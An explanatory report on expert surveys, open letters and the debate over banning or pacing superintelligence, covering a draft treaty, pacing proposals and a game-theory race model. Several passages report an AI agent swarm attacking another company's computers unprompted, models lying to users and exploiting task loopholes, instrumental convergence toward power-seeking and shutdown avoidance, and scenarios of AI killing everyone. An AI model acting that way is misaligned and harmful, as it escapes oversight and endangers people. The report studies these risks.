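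The AAAI's halt would go further than the Statement because it would apply to AGI and would stop research as well as the building of systems. A computer scientist might reject it to protect ordinary academic work and still accept a ban on machines that outperform everyone. Most respondents also doubted that scaling up current methods would be enough to reach AGI, which makes a halt seem less urgent. Support for the Statement among the same people could therefore be higher, though it would have to be much higher to reach a majority.

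| Survey | Respondents | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 | The pace of AI progress that would make them most optimistic about the future | About 35% slower, 27% current pace, 35% faster |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | The same | 34% slower, 29% current pace, 34% faster |
| UCL, reported April 2025 | Over 4,000 | Whether AI should develop as quickly as possible | About 40% no, 29% yes |
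| AAAI, 2025 | 475 | Halting AGI research until people can fully control AGI | About 70% against |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 | The pace of development of the most advanced AI | 39% slow it, 16% suspend it for a time, 26% keep the current pace |

AI Impacts asked about the pace of global AI progress over the next five years, not about laws. In 2023 the "much faster" group was three times the size of the "much slower" group, according to The Decoder. By the end of 2024 the "much slower" group had grown from 5 to 9 per cent. Researchers agreed far more about the need for AI safety work, with 72 per cent in favour of more.

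Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten researchers in the UCL survey said AI should not develop as quickly as possible. As with the public polls about speed, we cannot tell from this which policy they want. Of the same researchers, 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. Anyone who believes that AGI will come whatever governments do has little reason to support a law against it.

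The strongest demand for restraint comes from the newest and smallest survey, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 39.2 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI and 15.7 per cent wanted to suspend it temporarily. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, adds the two together and writes that more than half favour "slowing or stopping" it, although the 15.7 per cent who wanted to stop wanted only a temporary suspension.

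With 103 respondents, the margin of error would be nearly ten points even if Cybernews had picked them at random. The share among all researchers could therefore easily be below half, despite the combined 55 per cent in the sample. The survey followed a summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems, which may well have made researchers more cautious than they were in 2024. But Cybernews asked a different question and used a different kind of sample from the earlier survey, so comparing the two cannot show whether researchers' views changed.

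None of these surveys included a question about prohibiting superintelligence. By February 2026, pollsters had asked likely voters about the Statement's demand, almost word for word. Researchers have had many chances to sign the Statement, but only people who agree with it sign, so the signatures don't show what share of the field supports it.

### Why a 10 per cent risk does not settle the question

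In the 2024 survey, 51 per cent of researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, but only 34 per cent preferred slower progress. At least about 17 per cent therefore saw a risk that high but did not prefer slower progress.

Researchers can agree on the risk from AI and disagree about a ban without being inconsistent. To decide whether to support a ban, a researcher needs to estimate at least the risk without it, the risk with it, and the value of what it would prevent. AI Impacts measured only something close to the first. Two researchers might both put the risk at 10 per cent but expect a ban to have different effects. One thinks a worldwide ban would work and cut the risk to 2 per cent, while the other expects it to push development towards secretive or careless countries and raise the risk to 12 per cent. They have strong reasons to take opposite sides on the ban, yet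 they would give AI Impacts the same number.

Someone who supports a ban might also give a low estimate of the risk, such as 2 per cent, because they expect governments to prohibit superintelligence in time. The AI Impacts question did not specify what policies to assume, so researchers' estimates include their own guesses about what governments will do.

In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent of researchers thought good outcomes from AI that surpasses humans were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, so many of them have to weigh the possible gains against that risk.

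Interviews also show that researchers who share a specific fear may disagree about policy. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, since it could let AI improve itself very quickly. The interviewees disagreed about how to govern it, and some explained why particular safeguards might be worse than the problem. The sample is too small for the proportions to mean much.

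### Who counts as an expert

A survey's result depends heavily on which experts the organisers invite. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked how likely an "existential catastrophe" would be in the long run if machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
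|---|---|---|
| People at conferences on AGI | 65% | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 10% | 6% |

Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which the first two groups were drawn. Members of those groups knew them, were the most likely to reply, and saw three to four times as much risk as the Greek researchers. The figures are old and the groups small, but choosing whom to survey remains a problem because people who attend events about AGI have usually already decided that it is worth worrying or being excited about, while people who are famous for technical work may have given little thought to its long-term effects.

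AI Impacts reduces this problem by inviting authors from across the field, whatever their interest in risk. The 2024 survey's results represent researchers who published in 2023 at six venues, including NeurIPS, rather than everyone who knows about AI. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few people from the companies that build the most advanced models, because those companies publish less and less at such venues. Their staff see the newest systems first, but they also have money and careers at stake. Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth in AI's abilities, so surveying more company staff might produce different results.

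Most of the people AI Impacts invites to its surveys don't reply, and those who do may be unusually worried about AI or unusually interested in it. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 results, Korzekwa and co-authors report that most groups they compared responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the traits the organisers could check, but worried people may still have been more likely to answer within each group.

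If researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely as others to reply to AI Impacts in 2024, they would make up about 34 per cent of those invited, rather than the 51 per cent found among those who replied. That is a large error, but a third of the field would still have serious fears. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, since optimism is a reason to join it. The UCL survey's results need even more caution because its response rate was only about 4 per cent.

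Self-selected samples can be far more distorted. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University asked their audience nearly the same question, and the median answer was about 50 per cent, ten times the figure for researchers in 2023. They suspect that self-selection explains much of the difference, along with the later date and new wording that told people to assume "unimpeded" development.

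*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that technical experts are not necessarily good at predicting the future. In the 2024 survey, the median forecast was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, and an even chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. Both questions describe machines that can do all human work, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap between the answers.

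Researchers have also been too conservative about short-term progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a panel of experts about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute notes that one of OpenAI's models reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. Experts who underestimate the speed of progress may leave too little time for safety work. Their error does not show whether their estimates of extinction risk are too high or too low, and there is no record of past extinctions to check those estimates against.

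Some researchers know little about the arguments that AI could cause extinction. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad views of AI, as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they cannot. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power and avoid being shut down, because both help with almost any goal.

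The least concerned experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about them may make researchers more worried, or researchers who are already worried may be more likely to read about them. Either way, a survey of informed researchers would find more concern than AI Impacts did, but under the second explanation this would only be because it had selected people who were already worried.

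### How experts differ from the public

Experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. A Pew Research Center comparison in April 2025 found that 56 per cent of AI experts and 17 per cent of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, Portfolio reports. Experts also expected more progress than the public did in 71 per cent of the forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute compared.

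Despite this hope, more than half of the experts in Pew's study worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, as did more than half of the public. The two groups seem to differ more over whether to stop developing advanced AI. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 57 per cent of the public opposed developing expert-level AI for now, most of them only until someone had shown it was safe. When the AAAI offered its respondents a similar choice about AGI, about 70 per cent wanted the research to continue.

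Part of that gap may come from how the questions were worded, because "research" sounds more harmless than "development". A halt would also disrupt the careers of many AI researchers, while most members of the public would lose only future benefits that they may doubt they will ever get. Researchers also know how far today's systems are from doing some of the things the public fears.

### Whether anyone has measured a scientific consensus

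The Statement calls for scientists to agree that superintelligence will be built safely and controllably, but no survey has asked researchers whether developers will do so. The AI Impacts results make such a consensus unlikely, since it would be odd to call a technology safe and also give it a one in ten chance of ending human control of the future. Even if worried researchers were twice as likely to reply, a third of the field would put the risk that high. If two-thirds counts as a broad consensus, an official might just be able to claim there is one that the risk is below 10 per cent, but many people would not regard 9 per cent as safe.

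Surveys have not found a consensus for a ban either. The AAAI result points against one, and researchers in the AI Impacts surveys were evenly split over the pace of progress. Such disagreement would be enough to keep an existing prohibition in place under the Statement, but it gives legislators little basis for claiming that science requires a new one.

To measure both, a survey would have to ask the same researchers separately whether developers will be able to control superintelligence and whether the law should forbid it until they can. It would also have to be recent. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024, before the incidents and calls for a slowdown of 2026, and the only later survey of researchers' views on the pace of AI development had 103 respondents.

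## Why do experts who fear the same danger disagree about a ban?

According to TIME, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, has since called for prohibiting superintelligence, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic rejects even a pause. Experts who fear this risk disagree about how long it would take to make superintelligence safe and whether every country would stop. Opponents of prohibition also include experts who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon, and others who fear the power that governments would need to enforce a ban.

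### The case for prohibition

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the October 2025 Statement. They can support its conditional ban without thinking disaster is certain. In 2023, for example, Bengio, another founder of modern AI, put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are far more pessimistic. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Their colleagues Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft treaty, give the reasoning behind this fear:

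1. Developers do not write an AI's behaviour line by line. An automated training process sets hundreds of billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can read a goal from those numbers or write one in.
2. Companies still cannot reliably stop current models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. These are easier problems than controlling a superintelligence.
3. The hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.
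4. Such a system might kill everyone on purpose, for example to stop people from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

Scher and colleagues don't think governments need to be sure of this before they act. They consider a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, because governments already impose strict rules on the nuclear industry for risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. But the comparison justifies a ban only if the ban would lower the risk, and many opponents dispute that it would.

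### How the draft treaty would work

The treaty would start with the United States and China, which would run it through an executive council and press other countries to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

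The treaty would stop large training runs and any research that makes general AI more capable. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. To check that nobody was cheating, governments would take several steps:

- Intelligence agencies and police would find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.
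- Governments would track new chips from the factory, which is practical because few companies can make them.
- Inspectors at the monitored facilities, which would house every cluster worth more than about $500,000 at 2025 prices, would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.
- Officials would interview AI researchers and protect whistleblowers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research.

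Countries that broke the rules, or refused to join and tried to build superintelligence, would face sanctions. If sanctions failed, treaty members could use other means to disrupt the project, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or military force.

The limits on research are the most controversial part of the treaty. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary here because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. A system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would therefore take less than 10²² in a little over four years. The treaty requires no approval below 10²², so by then anyone could train that system legally. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the computation needed to about a seventh.

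The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years solving AI control problems, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse. A single project would then carry out any further development under global monitoring. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they want governments to prepare for a pause lasting decades.

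They acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to sign, and propose starting with easier steps such as sharing information. They also accept that the treaty might fail. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between keeping the treaty and racing to build superintelligence first.

### The case for pacing

Many people at AI companies want to be able to slow development without stopping it. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

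In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs asked the US government to back international work on technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not begin one. They turned to the government because competition discourages any company from slowing down first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly agree that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone".

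Six weeks later Amodei called for an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

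He proposes three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law now prevents such cooperation. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training new models throughout, but would spend more time making them safe.

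The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the essay, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The US and Chinese governments later agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, although it does not slow AI development.

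### A paper that both sides signed

People who support a prohibition can also support weaker measures. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including Hinton and Bengio, who want superintelligence prohibited, and Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, whose companies are building ever more capable AI. The company authors signed in a personal capacity.

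An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI does research that produces better AI, which then does research faster. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced models. GovAI's paper summary *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* explains that companies could add the equivalent of millions of researchers by running many copies of an AI at once. Years of progress might then take months or less.

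The 22 authors are not certain this will happen. A shortage of computing hardware, tasks that resist automation, or diminishing returns from research could slow the loop or prevent it. If the loop did begin, though, governments might have little time to respond, and a company or country with a small lead could gain a decisive advantage.

InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, lists the researchers' proposals. Companies would have to report how much of their research is done by AI and how quickly it is progressing, and independent auditors would work inside them. Governments would consider limits on the rate of progress, prepare emergency plans, and monitor risky experiments, with the power to stop them. People on both sides of the ban debate can support all of this, either as a first step or as an alternative to a ban.

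### How much time safety would take

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei's confidence depends partly on what researchers can learn from current models. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so there was little to study. Today's models can do both, and he believes another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. The treaty's supporters could reply that researchers would still have these models during a halt. They would not have more capable ones to study, however.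 Amodei would see that as a drawback, while Scher and colleagues would say the treaty is meant to prevent such models.

The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown of one or two years is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that many years are needed to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

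Scher and colleagues estimate that the American lead is about six months. If they are right, even Amodei's one or two years would be longer than the lead. Amodei hopes to preserve the lead by denying China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. That might gain time, but it could also make China less willing to sign an agreement.

The two sides also differ over how much Amodei's own proposals would slow AI. He suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model predicts that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Both estimates are highly uncertain.

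Supporters of a ban also worry about waiting too long. Nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, and chips become harder to track as they spread. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, therefore urges governments to act before "another warning shot". Some companies hope that AI will soon do much of the safety research, which would make a long halt unnecessary. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the safety problem, and that systems that could solve it may be unsafe themselves.

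Amodei's argument about AI's benefits is also personal, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so many people could die waiting for cures during a long halt. But extinction would also prevent every later cure. Whether a slower, safer path justifies risking those lives depends on how much safer it would be, and the two sides estimate that very differently.

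In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, his main objection to a pause is that China might not stop. Otherwise, his case depends on the benefits of AI and on his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds that Amodei's essay doesn't explain that belief or how Anthropic would find out if it was wrong.

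### Experts who doubt the premise

Yann LeCun, who won computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, with Hinton and Bengio, does not share their fear. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* describes him as sceptical of existential risk. He has long argued that chatbots lack a working understanding of the physical world and that more intelligent machines would not automatically want to dominate people. If he is right, a ban would restrict useful research to prevent an unlikely danger.

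The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that hospitals, courts and companies adopt new tools slowly, which leaves time to correct mistakes. They also think ability alone does not give a machine power, because people decide what it may control. They would prepare society to withstand accidents and misuse, and they oppose keeping AI in a few hands because a single failure could then affect everyone.

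Supporters of restraint answer each part of this argument. AI companies adopt new tools quickly. According to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, the 22 authors consider automated AI research the most likely source of an intelligence explosion, partly because companies can put an improved system to work as soon as they have built it. Scher and colleagues doubt that society could defend itself in time, because some weapons, such as engineered viruses, may be much easier to use than to stop.

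The July attack on Hugging Face is evidence against the idea that people always decide what a machine may control, but the agents caused little damage, and the attack does not show that superintelligence is near. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away can accept that today's agents need much better security and still see no reason for a ban.

### Definition, enforcement and power

Other opponents take the danger seriously but think a ban would fail or do harm. Dean Ball, who challenged the Statement's lack of detail, doubts that anyone can turn it into a workable law. A precise rule might also miss the danger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a researcher who thinks that the more concrete a limit on automated AI research becomes, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion that people fear.

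Scher and colleagues avoid having to define superintelligence by proposing a treaty that limits the computation used in training, which inspectors can measure. But this limit would forbid many harmless systems. It could also miss a dangerous system trained with much less computation, so the treaty restricts research as well.

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objects to a ban mainly because of enforcement. Soon after the Statement appeared, the institute pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence. It warned that an American ban would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". This warning applies less to a treaty that includes China, though Alibaba's plan is a reason to doubt that China would sign.

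Ball also worries about concentrated power, because an institution that could stop everyone else from building superintelligence would be in the best position to build it, and governments already control armies and police. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, and they propose narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. But they think the current path is worse, because if a company built the first superintelligence and it obeyed orders, between one and ten people might control it.

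Scher and colleagues compare their treaty with an uncontrolled race, which makes the treaty's risks look smaller. Someone who expects many companies to have similar systems, with none far ahead, would see less danger in leaving development to the market and more danger in a powerful international authority.

### When self-interest favours a pause

Many critics assume that a government would always gain by racing, even if every country would be better off if they all stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to test this assumption. It models two states that each choose to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that harms both. A state that pauses develops superintelligence with no risk of catastrophe.

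A safe victory is worth 1, and *C* is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. *W* is the winner's advantage, and if it is 1, the loser gets nothing. *p* is the probability that a state wins when both states make the same choice. *s* is the safety level of a racing state, here 0.85, and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. The benefit of racing depends on *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ.

If its rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing when:

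*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *p*) − 1

If its rival races, the condition is:

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *p*) − 1

Suppose the states are equally matched (*p* = 0.5), the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ = 0.1. Then *B* is 1.5, and a state benefits from pausing if *C* is at least 1.59 when its rival pauses, or at least 8.86 when its rival races. The table gives one state's expected payoff for three values of *C*.

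| Choices | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When a catastrophe is as bad as a safe victory is good (*C* = 1), each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a mutual pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios sees among AI companies. If the catastrophe is five times as bad (*C* = 5), each state does best by copying its rival, so a treaty could hold if each could check that the other had stopped. If it is ten times as bad (*C* = 10), a state should pause even if its rival races.

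A state that is behind needs a stronger reason to stop than the leader does. If the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning and the other conditions stay the same, it should match a rival's pause once *C* reaches 0.39, but the weaker state should do so only once *C* reaches 2.79. If the United States leads, China may therefore be harder to persuade, even if both governments fear a catastrophe equally.

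The model shows that a pause can be in a country's interest, but it doesn't show that a pause is in any country's interest today. Human extinction would surely be more than ten times as bad as winning the race would be good, but leaders act on what they believe, and many do not expect a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Some of their evidence is out of date, such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

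The model also favours a pause by assuming that it removes all risk and that one state still builds a safe superintelligence afterwards. That resembles a successful conditional ban, but a permanent ban would have different payoffs. States in the model cannot choose the option Amodei wants, which is to develop AI more slowly and carefully. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement.

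### What the insiders' warnings can show

Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026 because he put the risk of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, according to The Indian Express. Evan Hubinger, known for his research at Anthropic on AI systems that deceive their developers, also warned publicly that month. In November, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists at AI companies would need to speak out before Congress regulated the industry, Common Dreams reported.

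Such warnings show that some people with direct knowledge of the newest systems are seriously worried. A resignation is also harder to dismiss as marketing than an essay by a chief executive whose company is about to go public, as Anthropic was. But nobody learns the probability of extinction by working at an AI company, and colleagues with the same access can disagree. In August Anthropic had rated the risk of its models going out of control as "low", up from "very low".

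The warnings are also self-selected. An employee who thinks the danger is small has little reason to resign or publish a warning, so the public hears mostly from those who are worried. Coxon's figure is not unusual among researchers, since about half of those in the latest large survey put the risk at 10 per cent or more. But his figure was for everyone dying within ten years, while the survey question also covered a permanent loss of human power and had no such deadline.

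"Pacing the Frontier" has the same limitation on a larger scale. A copy of its signatures made on launch day lists 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total is too large to dismiss as a few discontented employees, but it does not show what share of staff agree. Some who did not sign may have thought the letter too weak, and others may have disagreed with it or feared for their jobs. The total also does not show how many signatories would support a ban, because they asked only for the means to slow AI down.

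## How did scientists' open letters grow into a mixed coalition?

The Future of Life Institute organised most of the open letters that led up to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Leaders of AI companies signed its early appeals, which asked mainly for careful research. After those companies ignored its 2023 call for a pause, the institute looked for allies elsewhere. The Statement brought in religious leaders, former officials and conservative commentators, and a longer declaration in 2026 added trade unions and faith organisations. Donors' money helped bring these groups together, and critics call the coalition a product of that money, but many of the groups already had their own complaints about AI companies.

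### Seven appeals since 2015

| Appeal | Organiser | Demand | Length | Signatories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter on research priorities, January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | More research on making AI reliable and beneficial | A few paragraphs, with a research agenda | Thousands, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk | Musk gave $10 million for research grants |
| Letter on autonomous weapons, July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | A ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control | A few paragraphs | Over 1,000 researchers at launch | No treaty by September 2026 |
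| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Future of Life Institute | Voluntary guidance for AI research | 23 principles | Sam Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis and many researchers | Companies raced each other anyway |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | About 600 words | Over 30,000 | No major company paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | 22 words | Hundreds, including the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | Wide attention, but no policy attached |
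| Call for red lines, September 2025 | Three AI policy and research groups | An international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do | A few paragraphs | Over 200 people and 70 organisations | No binding agreement a year later |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A conditional prohibition | 30 words | Hundreds at launch, about 65,000 by the end of the month | Bills to ban superintelligence in 2026 |

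Nobody had to give anything up to sign the January 2015 letter. The July letter asked for a ban on autonomous weapons, and it has achieved little. At a New York forum in September 2026, ministers and UN officials were still urging countries to start negotiating a treaty. Eleven years have passed without one, even though few people expect great benefits from autonomous weapons, and that is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants to ban superintelligence.

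The Asilomar principles came out of a conference in California attended by more than 100 leading figures in technology, including representatives of Google, Intel and Apple. One principle asked developers to cooperate so that competition would not lead them to cut corners on safety. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, thinks his former colleagues put shareholders before safety. They now run large companies that are competing to reach artificial general intelligence first.

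The pause letter was the institute's first direct challenge to those companies, and none of them complied. In *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, O'Brien (2025) notes that Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, was quietly founding an AI company at the time. The letter also provoked a rival one, covered by Fortune (2023) in July 2023, in which BCS, the British professional body for computing, described AI as a force for good and not a threat to humanity's existence.

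Mowshowitz thinks the pause letter did lasting damage. Opponents still use it to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if everyone with such concerns had wanted to stop development in 2023. He was glad at first that the letter existed, but now thinks he was wrong to be.

### Why experts signed the pause letter

Many experts who signed the letter did not expect a pause, and some did not want one. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed 143 people, mostly the earliest signatories with public addresses. Thirty-seven responded, and the students spoke to 21 signatories in person. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not share the letter's fear of an apocalypse.

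Some signatories barely agreed with the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

The signatories wanted people to pay attention. Some hoped to give developers an excuse to slow down in a race that no company could safely leave on its own. Others wanted governments to act. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

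The signatories also worried about different things, including false information, emotional attachment to chatbots, fraud, job losses and AI weapons. They disagreed most about what should happen next. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought nobody should build anything more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1 per cent chance of it wiping out humanity. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing, although the letter he had signed asked companies to stop.

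The study is small. Only about a quarter of the people contacted took part, and Struckman and Kupiec deliberately wrote to nearly every early signatory from MIT, their own university. They wrote the paper for a course, and it was not peer reviewed, though the interviewees checked how it represented them. We cannot estimate from it what share of the letter's signatories had doubts, but it does show that a signature is poor evidence that someone supports the policy in a long letter.

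### Shorter appeals

The extinction statement of May 2023 avoided most of these disagreements by not asking for any particular law or action. David Krueger, an AI professor, initiated it, and the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published it. It only ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei could sign it while continuing to build more powerful AI.

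The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives two reasons for being so short. Experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a public list would create "common knowledge" of how many shared that concern. A belief is common knowledge when people hold it, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. A researcher who privately fears extinction may keep quiet if she expects her colleagues to laugh, but she has less reason to once hundreds of them have signed.

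The call for red lines went further by setting governments a deadline. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley organised the call and launched it at the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They suggested examples of red lines but left the final choice to governments. Aguirre reports that at the following year's Assembly, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

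### How the institute assembled the Statement

The Statement on Superintelligence is almost as short as the extinction statement but calls for a legal prohibition. Hardin's launch release credits the Future of Life Institute as a whole, without naming a drafter. The organisers seem to have borrowed the format from 2023, because their introduction also calls the text "succinct" and says it aims to create common knowledge, this time of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

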